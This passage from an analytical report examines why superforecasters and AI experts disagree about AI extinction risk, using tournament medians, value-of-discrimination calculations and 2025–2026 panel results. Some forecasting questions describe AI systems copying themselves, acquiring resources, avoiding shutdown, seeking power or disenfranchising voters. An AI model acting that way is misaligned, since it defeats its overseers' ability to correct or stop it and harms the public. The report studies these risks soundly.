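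The groups' similar totals may also refer to different disasters. In the forecasts for 2100, very low well-being accounted for about 85% of the sceptics' total risk from the listed outcomes and extinction for less than 1%, whereas extinction made up most of the concerned group's total. The thousand-year forecasts cover the list as a whole, so a sceptic who gave 30% may have been thinking mainly of permanent surveillance states, while a concerned participant who gave 40% may have been thinking mainly of human extinction. The forecasts therefore don't show that the sceptics expected the same catastrophe as the concerned group but at a later date.

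The sceptics put the risk highest in the 22nd century, at 12%. From 2200 to 3023 they put it at less than 3% a century on average, although they expected AI to take charge in 2450. They apparently thought AI could do great harm while people were still in charge of it, perhaps because people would be the ones using it. A slow transfer of power can help explain why they thought extinction was unlikely this century, but it doesn't account for their whole view of the danger.

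### What would bring the groups together

If the groups disagreed only about what AI would be able to do, evidence about its abilities should narrow the gap. The organisers tested this by asking participants for their cruxes. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas, and the organisers chose 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for forecasts of about an hour. Each participant gave the probability that an event would happen and the risk of existential catastrophe if it did. The organisers then calculated the risk if it didn't.

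They scored each question by its value of discrimination, which is how much two people can expect their disagreement to shrink when they learn the answer. With D for the size of the disagreement and p for the chance of a yes, it is:

VOD = D(now) − [p·D(if yes) + (1 − p)·D(if no)]

The two people usually have different values of p, so the organisers combined them by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The organisers measured D on a logarithmic scale, by how much each person's forecasting score would improve if they switched to the other's probability and the other turned out to be right. A positive result means the answer should bring the two people closer together, and a negative result means it should move them further apart.

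Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an invented pair who disagree only about whether AGI will arrive. Alice is 99% sure that it will and puts the chance of catastrophe at 60%. Bob puts AGI at 1% and catastrophe at 1%, but he too would put catastrophe at 60% if AGI came. Their disagreement is now about 1.28. It would be zero with AGI and about 1.53 without it. Since their combined probability of AGI is 50%, the expected disagreement is about 0.77, so learning whether AGI arrives should remove about 40% of their current disagreement. If arrival explained the real gap, some question about arrival should have produced a similar reduction.

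No question came close to closing the disagreement. The best question for the most pairs was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the middle-ranked pair, it would close about 5% of the disagreement.

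That pair were Blake, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.20%, and Yael, a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%. Blake put the chance of a yes at 15% and Yael at 31.5%, which combine to about 22%. After a yes, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap between them from 22.7 points to about 30. After a no, Blake would stay close to 0.20% and Yael would drop to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Weighting the two cases by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the organisers' logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%.

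Most of the expected convergence came from concerned participants lowering their risk estimates if years passed without such a finding. The median sceptic thought such a finding only 1% likely, but would raise their risk estimate tenfold, to 1%, if it happened. The median concerned participant would then put the risk at 25%, so the groups would still differ by a factor of 25. Some concerned participants said a positive finding would reassure them a little, because it would mean that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time.

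The question resolves yes only if an evaluator finds all three abilities, either in the real world or in tests that closely resemble it. If evaluators disagree, a panel decides what most of them believe. An incident in which an AI system avoids shutdown or copies itself would not be enough unless an evaluator also found all three abilities. The question can resolve yes at any time before the deadline of 31 December 2030, but it can't resolve no until then.

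The question closest to arrival was whether world output would exceed its previous yearly high by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The two groups' forecasts did not overlap. The sceptics' ran from 0.1% to 11.2%, with a median of 2%, and the concerned group's from 15% to 75%, with a median of 43%. Learning the answer would widen the middle-ranked pair's disagreement about AI risk by about 5%, whereas it should narrow that disagreement a lot if the groups differed only about arrival.

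It would do so because the participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 thought it would make existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took explosive growth as a sign that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous. Others reasoned that people could hardly get so much useful work out of AI unless they had learned to control it. Both groups were split between these two views, so a correct forecast of growth would not show that a group was right about the danger.

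The minus 5% is fragile, since it comes from 121 pairs of people who would move in different directions, and a calculation from the group medians shows some convergence instead. The forecasts that assume growth are better evidence. If output did jump by 2070, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.5% and the median concerned participant at 26%, which is 52 times as high. If the groups disagreed only about whether advanced AI arrives, those two numbers would be about the same.

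Arrival still matters under this definition, accounting for about 44% of the ratio between the groups when each group's chance of growth is multiplied by its risk after growth. But the sceptics' product is only 0.01%, about a twelfth of their total risk, so this calculation leaves out most of the risk they forecast.

Forecasts of nearer-term abilities separated the groups even less. The sceptics thought it slightly more likely than the concerned group did that AI would reliably write 10,000 lines of faultless code by 2030 (70% against 65%), and twice as likely that it would solve one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics by then (20% against 10%). The sceptics did not doubt that AI would become impressive, and more evidence of it would not have changed their minds about extinction. The median sceptic would put the risk of extinction at 0.12% whether or not AI could write the code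 by 2030.

### What experts most wanted to know

In a related study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions through longer interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, held between May 2022 and October 2023. They asked each person which plausible events would most change their estimate of AI extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. They scored the questions by value of information, which is how far one person expects an answer to move their own forecast. A question about an alarming but almost impossible event scores low, because the person expects to learn only that it didn't happen.

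The experts, whose average estimate of extinction was 17%, tended to learn most from questions about alignment and concrete harm. One of their more informative questions was whether, by 2030, AI would take away some of people's ordinary powers on a large scale, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Another was whether, by 2050, developers would have to try to disable an expensive AI system that had begun to seek power. A third was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI in 2070. The first two are about AI gaining power over people or resisting control. The third combines arrival with safety, since an aligned AGI could be missing either because nobody has built AGI or because nobody has aligned it.

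Eight superforecasters also rated the questions. They valued concrete harms too, but gave less weight to alignment. Their most informative question was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. It scored 6.3%, where 100% is what a forecaster would learn from being told for certain whether AI causes extinction. A popular question from a forecasting website about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%, and one about a well-known bet on the Turing test scored 0.27%.

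As in the adversarial collaboration, the superforecasters expected to learn far more from seeing AI do serious harm while people failed to stop it than from seeing it match human intelligence. Progress in deep learning mattered somewhat to them, since a question about the revenue it would bring in by 2030 ranked third, at 1.7%. That was about a quarter of the score for the question about deaths and a failed response, which is about how well people can keep control of a technology that has already arrived. A low score can mean that a forecaster already feels sure of the answer, though, and eight people are too few to rank questions with much confidence.

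## The case that the survey numbers cannot support an exact split

The estimate that arrival accounts for about a fifth of the gap rests on four medians from the postmortem survey. The median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13% among superforecasters and 20% among AI experts. Their median chances of extinction by 2100, if AGI had arrived by then, were 1% and 6%. Critics can object to the wording of the questions, the use of medians, the choice of respondents, and putting any probability on extinction.

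One way to judge how much these objections matter is to calculate how large the errors must be for arrival to explain half of the ratio between the groups. The groups differ by a factor of 1.54 on arrival and 6 on the risk after it, so correcting the errors would have to cut the 6 to 1.54, a 3.9-fold reduction. This threshold is this report's calculation, as are the ratios, shares and worked examples below. Shares are in doublings, as before, unless the text mentions percentage points.

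### Extinction from AI or from anything

The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI. The survey, as Hadshar quotes it, asked people to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070 and then give "the probability of human extinction" by 2100 or 2200, without mentioning a cause. Someone who read the question literally would have included the risk from nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids.

The answers give some reason to suspect that people ignored the assumption they were given. The superforecasters' 1% matches the tournament's superforecaster median for extinction from all causes by 2100, and the AI experts' 6% matches the median among experts of all kinds. These matches may be coincidences, since people tend to answer in round numbers. The AI experts also gave 6% when told to assume AGI but only 3% when told to assume transformative AI, so at least some of them were paying attention to the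 assumption.

We can't tell from the medians how much of the 1% and the 6% is risk from AI, but we can work out what different shares would imply.

| Assumption about the part due to AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Arrival's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of both answers | 1% | 6% | 19% |
| All except a small allowance for other causes | 0.91% | 5.5% | 19% |
| Only as much as the tournament's AI medians | 0.38% | 3% | 17% |
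| All of the superforecasters' answer, half of the experts' | 1% | 3% | 28% |
| All of the superforecasters' answer, a third of the experts' | 1% | 2% | 38% |

The small allowance subtracts 0.09 points from the superforecasters' figure, the sum of their medians for nuclear war, pathogens and natural causes. It subtracts 0.5 points from the AI experts' figure, roughly what the nuclear experts gave for nuclear war.

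The last row shows close to the largest effect the wording could have. These AI experts had already put extinction caused by AI at 2% without assuming AGI, and few of them can have thought AI was less likely to kill everyone if AGI arrived early. The true figure for the risk from AI given AGI is therefore probably at least 2% for the experts and at most 1% for the superforecasters. The wording could double arrival's share, but it couldn't by itself make arrival the larger component.

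### Multiplying medians

The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for all causes. Some of the difference may come from causes that the organisers didn't ask about. But medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for all causes. Similarly, the median chance that advanced AI arrives, multiplied by the median risk once it does, need not equal the median overall risk from AI, which is a more serious problem for the split.

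Suppose a group has three members, who all think AI can cause extinction only if AGI arrives.

| | Chance of arrival | Risk given arrival | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Ben | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Carla | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 4% |

The median chance of arrival times the median risk is 1%, a quarter of the median total. If a second group had three members who all agreed with Carla, the two groups would have the same median chance of arrival and median risk, but their median totals would differ by a factor of four. That difference comes entirely from how each person's two estimates are paired, so the medians for arrival and risk cannot explain it.

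The estimates of the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument show that errors of this size occur in practice. Their medians for his last three premises, 25%, 5% and 40%, multiply to 0.5%. That should be the risk if his first three premises were certain, so the overall risk should be no higher, but they directly estimated it at 1%. Their direct estimate is nearly 5 times the product of all six medians. That is more than the factor of 3.9 needed to make the two components equal, though the use of medians may not explain the whole discrepancy.

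Geometric means would avoid the problem in principle, because the geometric mean of a set of products always equals the product of the geometric means. But a group's geometric mean is the nth root of its n answers multiplied together, so a single answer of zero makes it zero. On each of four extinction questions, between five and eight superforecasters answered exactly zero, according to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's individual forecasts. The paper's averages exclude zeros, which removes the most sceptical people, most of whom were superforecasters. Ordinary means have the opposite weakness, since a few very high answers dominate them.

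Two expert reviews published by The Unjournal, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2*, appear to criticise the tournament's statistics on similar grounds. The evaluators' summary is quoted in *Deep Analysis*, a machine-written comparison of the working paper's versions that is labelled as unverified. If the quotations are accurate, the evaluators objected that the paper used unsuitable methods of aggregation and did not estimate dependence. Ann's group differs from the group of Carlas in the dependence between each person's answers.

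The best reply is that an error from multiplying medians changes the split only if it affects one group more than the other. In the postmortem survey it seems to have affected both about equally, since each group's product was about 60% of its direct forecast. Two different errors could still have cancelled out, so a better check would be to multiply each person's own answers before taking medians, which would require the individual responses.

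### What 23 answers can settle

Only 23 AI experts answered the conditional questions. If they were a random sample of a larger population of AI experts, the standard 95% interval for that population's median would run from their seventh-lowest answer to their seventh-highest. Five people answered the question about Bostrom affirming AGI. With a random sample that small, even the full range of answers would contain the population's median only about 94% of the time.

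The interval is wider the more people disagree, and they disagree widely about extinction. In the tournament, most of the AI experts' forecasts for 2100 were spread fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between one in a thousand and near certainty. If the 23 conditional answers were spread over a similar range, the interval would extend by a factor of about 4.2 in each direction. The experts' 6% would then be compatible with anything from about 1.4% to 25%, and the share of the gap that comes from whether advanced AI arrives could be anywhere from 55% (at 1.4%) to 12% (at 25%).

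So sampling error alone could make the two components about equal, but only at the extreme end of the interval. The experts' 20% for AGI by 2070 comes from the same few people, which adds uncertainty. The Unjournal also objects, in a summary quoted in *Deep Analysis*, that the paper's confidence intervals do not capture the uncertainty properly. Such intervals account only for sampling error, not for whether the question was clear or the right people were in the sample.

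The bias from nonresponse is easier to measure. Leaving out the participants who never answered the survey lowers the median tournament forecast for AI extinction among both superforecasters and experts, so the nonrespondents were, on the whole, more worried than those who answered. Because both medians fall, the ratio between them changes only from 7.9 to 8.9.

The lack of payment and the release of ChatGPT make the survey's answers less comparable with the tournament forecasts. They matter less for the split, because each group forecast both the arrival of advanced AI and the risk after its arrival in the same survey. ChatGPT's release would have distorted the split much only if it had changed one group's view of the danger but not the other's.

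### Who counts as an expert

The gap also depends on which members of each group one counts. Hadshar gives separate medians for the top 20% of each group by reciprocal score.

| Question | Top superforecasters (n=16) | Top AI experts (n=5) | Ratio | Ratio in the full groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.002% | 0.08% | 40 | 37 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.088% | 0.24% | 2.7 | 7.9 |
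| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 1.82% | 3% | 1.6 | 5.6 |

For extinction by 2100, the gap falls from 2.6 percentage points to 0.15. Hadshar gives no conditional forecasts for these 21 people, but if their probabilities that advanced AI arrives also differed by a factor of 1.54, that difference would account for about 43% of their smaller gap.

The earlier result about catastrophe and extinction also depends on which forecasters are included. In the full groups, most of the disagreement about extinction by 2100 already appears in the catastrophe forecasts. Among the top scorers, superforecasters and experts differ by a factor of about 1.65 both on the chance of a catastrophe and on the chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction, so each step contributes half of the disagreement.

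Treating the top scorers' smaller gap as the true one would be a mistake, because the group includes only five experts and the ratio for 2050 didn't shrink. Selecting people by reciprocal score also favours low forecasts, because the strongest proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts and so would often have scored poorly. Excluding them narrows the gap whether or not they were right about AI.

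The 2023 adversarial collaboration has the opposite bias, since its organisers picked concerned participants whom they expected to put the total risk above 10%. Anyone who does so, and who thinks a catastrophe requires advanced AI to arrive, must also put the risk given arrival above 10%, because the chance of arrival cannot exceed 100%. The selection therefore favoured people who consider advanced AI very dangerous.

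The selection doesn't determine why the sceptics disagree, however. A sceptic could put the risk below 1% by doubting that powerful AI will arrive or by thinking it fairly safe. The sceptics in that project gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, which the selection did not require. That forecast is evidence that the disagreement is about the risk once powerful AI arrives, even though the recruitment partly determined the size of the gap.

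The choice of experts therefore affects the size of the gap more than any of the other objections. A different definition of "AI expert" could easily give a gap of 3 or 30 instead of 8, and there is no reason to think the share due to whether advanced AI arrives would stay the same.

### Percentages and odds

People are bad at expressing very small probabilities, and how they are asked can affect their answers more than what they believe. The institute found a dramatic example in a survey of 912 college graduates that it ran alongside the tournament. The graduates came largely from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the tournament's other results with the institute.

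When the graduates answered in percentages, their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X". It first showed them ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for AI extinction.

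The second AI figure is 600,000 times smaller than the first. Two things changed at once, so the experiment can't show whether the odds or the examples caused the drop. People who have just read about lightning and presidents may take those examples as a hint about how large a number is expected. Either way, the public's 2% can hardly be a stable belief.

The threshold of 3.9 looks very small compared with an effect of that size. The percentage format would reach it by inflating the experts' answers about four times as much as the superforecasters'. The institute did not run the experiment on tournament participants, so we don't know whether this happened. Superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, and many of the experts had thought about extinction for years, so both should be less suggestible than the public, but the format could still have inflated their answers by a factor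 of ten or a hundred.

The tournament's materials may also have influenced the forecasts. They listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%, and the Unjournal's evaluators asked whether these had anchored participants. If the list pulled everyone towards 5%, the superforecasters' estimates would have been even lower without it, and the published gap is too small. If it mainly raised the experts' estimates, the gap is too large.

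Rounding adds a smaller error. The superforecasters' median was 1% whether they were asked to assume AGI or transformative AI, which suggests that many of them answered in whole numbers. If their unrounded median were anywhere between 0.5% and 1.5%, arrival would account for between 15% and 24% of the gap.

The forecasts for AI catastrophe partly avoid the problem, because their medians of 2.13% and 12% are in a range that people use more often. These medians still differ by a factor of 5.6. If arrival accounts for a factor of 1.54, the risk after arrival accounts for the remaining factor of about 3.7, and arrival's share of the gap is 25%. However, the odds format greatly reduced the public's estimates of catastrophe as well. The effect of the answer format is the hardest objection to the survey to dismiss, because it could be very large and nobody has measured it in superforecasters or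 experts.

### What people learn from assuming AGI

Even a perfect answer to the conditional question would not measure how much danger AGI adds to the world, because someone told to assume AGI by 2070 also learns something about the kind of world in which it could arrive so early. In that world, progress was probably fast, investment high, and AGI easier to build than many people had thought.

A superforecaster might think two kinds of world are possible. In one, AGI is easy to build, so many developers can do it and nobody has much time to prepare. In the other, building AGI takes decades of difficult research, so people have time to develop adequate safety measures.

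| | Chance that the world is like this | Chance of AGI by 2070 | Extinction risk given AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is easy to build | 10% | 70% | 1.7% |
| AGI is hard to build | 90% | 6.7% | 0.2% |

This hypothetical forecaster puts AGI by 2070 at 13% and extinction given AGI at 1%, the same as the superforecasters' medians. The 1% is that high because AGI is easy to build in more than half of the futures where it arrives by 2070, and those futures are riskier. If every possible world received finished plans for AGI, the average extinction risk would be only 0.35%.

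The difference affects what "arrival's share" means. Raising the superforecasters' chance of AGI to the experts' 20%, while keeping the risk given AGI at 1%, closes only about 7% of the percentage-point gap between the products. But if our imaginary superforecaster moves to 20% because new evidence makes the easy world more likely, the risk given AGI rises too, and the total goes up by 0.13 points, or about 12% of the gap. Persuading people that AGI is coming could therefore narrow the disagreement by more than we would calculate by holding that risk fixed.

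News of explosive growth could also narrow the gap by less. Some participants in the 2023 project took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control AI, so the news would lower their estimate of the danger.

This objection applies only to using the split to predict what would happen if someone changed their mind about arrival. Asking people directly how they would react to specific news, as the 2023 project did, is a better way to predict that. The split can still describe where two people differ, because the law of total probability holds for any consistent set of beliefs, whatever causes what.

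### Probabilities without a tested method

Some critics would reject any attempt to split the gap. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay first published in 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that forecasts of extinction from AI are little more than guesses expressed as numbers. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's own judgement.

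Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and changing which drivers count as similar might change the estimate by about 20%. Political events are harder to match to past cases, but Tetlock has argued that even Greece leaving the euro could be compared with other failed negotiations or with countries leaving other international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is much less like anything that has happened before. People have compared it with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but these comparisons don't help much in estimating how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

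There is also no theory from which to calculate the risk from AI. For asteroids, physics and records of past impacts give a usable estimate. The tournament's results fit this argument well. Superforecasters and experts almost agreed on the risk of extinction from natural causes, but differed by a factor of eight on AI. Estimates from outside the tournament differ even more. Among those that Hadshar collected, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 at 10%, and Fodor put it at 0.0005%, a 20,000-fold difference on nearly the same question.

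The critics' main concern is policy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a reason they could accept, and that a number nobody can explain is not such a reason. They don't object to forecasting extinction as academic research, and Narayanan advises the institute's later panel of AI experts.

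Other researchers are less pessimistic about method. Beard, Rowe and Fox, in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They found no single best method, but recommended wider use of structured ways of consulting experts, such as the Delphi technique, in which people forecast separately, see one another's reasons and then revise. The tournament followed a similar pattern, but Karger and colleagues accept that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can predict rare or unprecedented events.

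Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the tournament gives no good reason to believe 3% rather than 0.38%, or the reverse. But the split is a claim about what two groups believe, and people can disagree in a definite way even if neither side can justify its numbers. A survey can show that one person fears flying more than another because she thinks crashes are less survivable, without showing how survivable crashes are. The criticism does rule out assuming that we know more about the larger component. Forecasts of whether advanced AI will arrive can at least draw on trends in computing power, spending and test scores. Forecasts of the danger after it arrives, where most of the disagreement seems to lie, have much less evidence to draw on.

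Some decisions also depend less on the numbers than the dispute over them suggests. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. When asked in the postmortem survey how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second. They apparently thought AI was neglected, which is a reason to spend more on it even without a precise estimate of the risk.

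### Conclusions that survive

The safest conclusion is that the gap between the tournament's groups does not come only from disagreement about whether AGI arrives. If it did, the AI experts' estimate of AI risk given AGI would have to be no higher than the superforecasters' 1%, even though the experts put AI extinction at 2% without assuming AGI. Only a large error in how one group used small probabilities could produce that inconsistency.

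The conditional component is also more likely than not the larger one when advanced AI means AGI by 2070. No single objection whose size we can estimate comfortably reaches the threshold of 3.9, but several moderate errors in the same direction could together. Halving the experts' 6% to 3% because of the wording, and then to 1.5% because of sampling error, would be enough.

Other studies with different weaknesses point the same way, which is the reason to doubt that this happened. The questions in Carlsmith's review and in the 2023 project were explicitly about AI, so the survey's ambiguous wording can't have affected them. In both, the sceptical side gave advanced AI at least as high a chance of arriving as the worried side did, but still put the risk far lower. These studies are not fully independent of the survey, because they also used small groups from the same circles and asked for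 answers in percentages. They are much better evidence against the objections about wording and chance than against those about selection and answer format.

If advanced AI is defined as transformative AI, it is uncertain even which component is larger. The groups differ only slightly more on arrival than on the risk after it, so an error of a factor of 1.3 would reverse the order, and rounding alone could produce an error that large.

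Arrival's share of the gap comes out at 19% when counting doublings and 23% when averaging percentage points, but that difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the medians behind these figures. For AGI by 2070, the survey supports the claim that arrival probably accounts for less than half of the gap, but nothing much more precise.

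## What resolved questions and the 2025–2026 panel forecasts show

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on 38 of the tournament's shorter-run questions that had resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, clean energy, carbon capture and AI. In 2026 it also asked experts and superforecasters when AGI would arrive and how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, as part of a repeated survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The ratios, products and implied figures below are this report's calculations.

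### AI progress that beat both forecasts

Four of the results concerned AI. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long passages). The fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

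| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. Each ratio shows how far that result should shift trust from one group to the other. After the olympiad result, someone who had thought both groups equally reliable about AI progress should favour the experts by 3.7 to 1. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65, but that counts largely the same evidence four times, since rapid improvement in language models lay behind every result. Together, the four results probably deserve not much more weight than a single one.

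The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on clean technology, which both groups expected to advance faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on AI, where this made their forecasts more accurate.

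Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best group of participants from the worst, a difference that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Cautious forecasters would score well on such questions even if they could not recognise a real break with the past.

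The institute then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various long-run risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. This doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions. The accuracy scores were so close together, and the results about AI so few (only four), that the comparison could have missed a real link. For now, though, nobody can defend a high or low estimate of AI risk by citing the short-run accuracy of the people who hold it.

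### Why this is mostly news about arrival

The AI results measure what systems can do. A forecaster who thought olympiad gold was ten years away now has good reason to expect AGI sooner. But a gold medal doesn't show whether a more capable system would seek power, or whether people would notice and stop it, which is what the groups disagreed about once they assumed AGI. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had already forecast that impressive coding by 2030 would not change their estimate of extinction risk.

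Such news might do little to close the gap, judging by the figures from the postmortem survey. Suppose both groups doubled their chance of AGI by 2070, to 26% for the superforecasters and 40% for the AI experts, but didn't change their estimates of the risk with AGI or without it. The superforecasters' total risk would rise from 0.225% to 0.34%, and the experts' from 2% to 3%. The experts' figure would still be about nine times as high, and the difference would have grown from 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points. The gap would narrow if only the superforecasters raised their chance of AGI, but progress beat the experts' forecasts too.

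Fast progress can still indirectly affect the risk once advanced AI arrives. In written answers to LEAP's 2026 survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because society and policymakers have less time to adapt. Someone who now expects AGI sooner may therefore consider it riskier.

A second possible link is that the superforecasters' method suits AI badly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post written after conversations with people at the institute, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. For example, in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. Some experts see nothing wrong with the method. They argue that AI abilities tend to rise together, so the misses may be one piece of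 bad luck that will not last. Others suspect that the usual winning strategy, starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly, works worse for AI than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws.

If the method is at fault, it could also distort forecasts of danger, because the base rate for human extinction is also close to zero. But the comparison is limited, because superforecasters had no record of growing AI disasters to overlook like the years of rising test scores that a forecaster could have extended.

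### Whose record to trust

Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to work out whether faster science is worth its dangers. He puts the chance that the superforecasters, rather than the experts, are right at about 3 in 4. He was writing about engineered pandemics, but people make the same argument about AI. He points out that participants with lower estimates of catastrophic risk were better at predicting other people's forecasts, and that those with high estimates showed signs of a bias towards pessimism. He also thinks the limited record of longer-range forecasts slightly favours superforecasters.

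Part of that record comes from David Rhys Bernard, who in 2023 asked academics and superforecasters to predict the effects of development programmes after two to nine years. Their best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters were better at judging the range a result would fall in. The rest comes from a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, in which futurists and biosecurity experts forecast biological attacks from 2013 to 2022. Their lowest probabilities add up to 1.23 expected attacks, their middle ones to 2.75 and their highest to 5.4. Apparently one attack happened. Clancy counts this as evidence for the superforecasters because their median forecast in the tournament was about as low as that of the least worried fifth of experts.

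One attack is weak evidence for the lowest figures over the middle ones. If attacks occur independently, the chance of exactly one is about 36% under the lowest figures (1.23 expected attacks) and 18% under the middle ones (2.75), a difference of only a factor of two. Each of the tournament's four AI results favoured the experts by at least a factor of two.

Other evidence about AI is consistent with this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, who tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. It reports that the forecasts of both AI experts and superforecasters were far too low at first, and that by the second year the machine learning researchers had improved but the superforecasters were still underestimating progress.

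Clancy's other reasons are also open to doubt. The superforecasters were better at predicting other people's forecasts, but that advantage came from predicting one another's. Clancy argues that anything the experts knew at the start should have reached the superforecasters during months of discussion. But hardly anyone changed their mind during those months, so the superforecasters may have heard what the experts knew and given it too little weight.

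The experts' better record covers only test scores and a mathematics competition. It doesn't show that they are right about the danger, because no resolved question has yet tested either group's view of what happens after AGI arrives. But that record does make general forecasting skill a poor reason to dismiss the experts. Even Clancy's odds wouldn't justify dismissing them. Giving a 3 in 4 weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction and a 1 in 4 weight to the experts' 3% produces an average of about 1%, nearly three quarters of which comes from the experts' estimate.

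The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. But she told readers of her work that predictions differ so widely because we are "clueless", according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). If she is right, the superforecasters' record on other subjects is weak evidence that they are closer to the truth on this one.

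One of the questions resolving in 2030 is whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. A yes would favour the experts by a factor of nine, while a no would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.1. Either answer would mostly be evidence about whether advanced AI arrives, rather than about the risk once it does.

### Agreement about AGI in 2026

LEAP began in June 2025. Its experts include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. Its superforecasters come from much the same pool as those of 2022, but the experts are a different and broader group. They also spend much less time on their answers than the tournament's participants did. The median expert took 44 minutes per survey in the first three rounds, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

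The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question about AGI that the panel answered in April and May 2026. AGI meant a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. It could cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed, and the year they expected this, assuming it happened.

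The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the probability at 80%. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

These are forecasts of the panel's opinion, just as the tournament's forecasts were of Bostrom's. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks half the panel won't call it AGI until 2050 should answer 2050. This makes the dates harder to interpret as forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but it matters less for comparing the groups, since both were forecasting the same panel's opinion.

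The experts' forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the superforecasters' imply about the same chance by 2047 (the 80% multiplied by the 50% chance of arrival by the median year). On the Bostrom question in 2022, AI experts gave 46% for 2050 and superforecasters gave 20.5%. The experts' probability has hardly changed since then, while the superforecasters' has roughly doubled. It rose even though LEAP's definition looks at least as demanding as the Bostrom question's.

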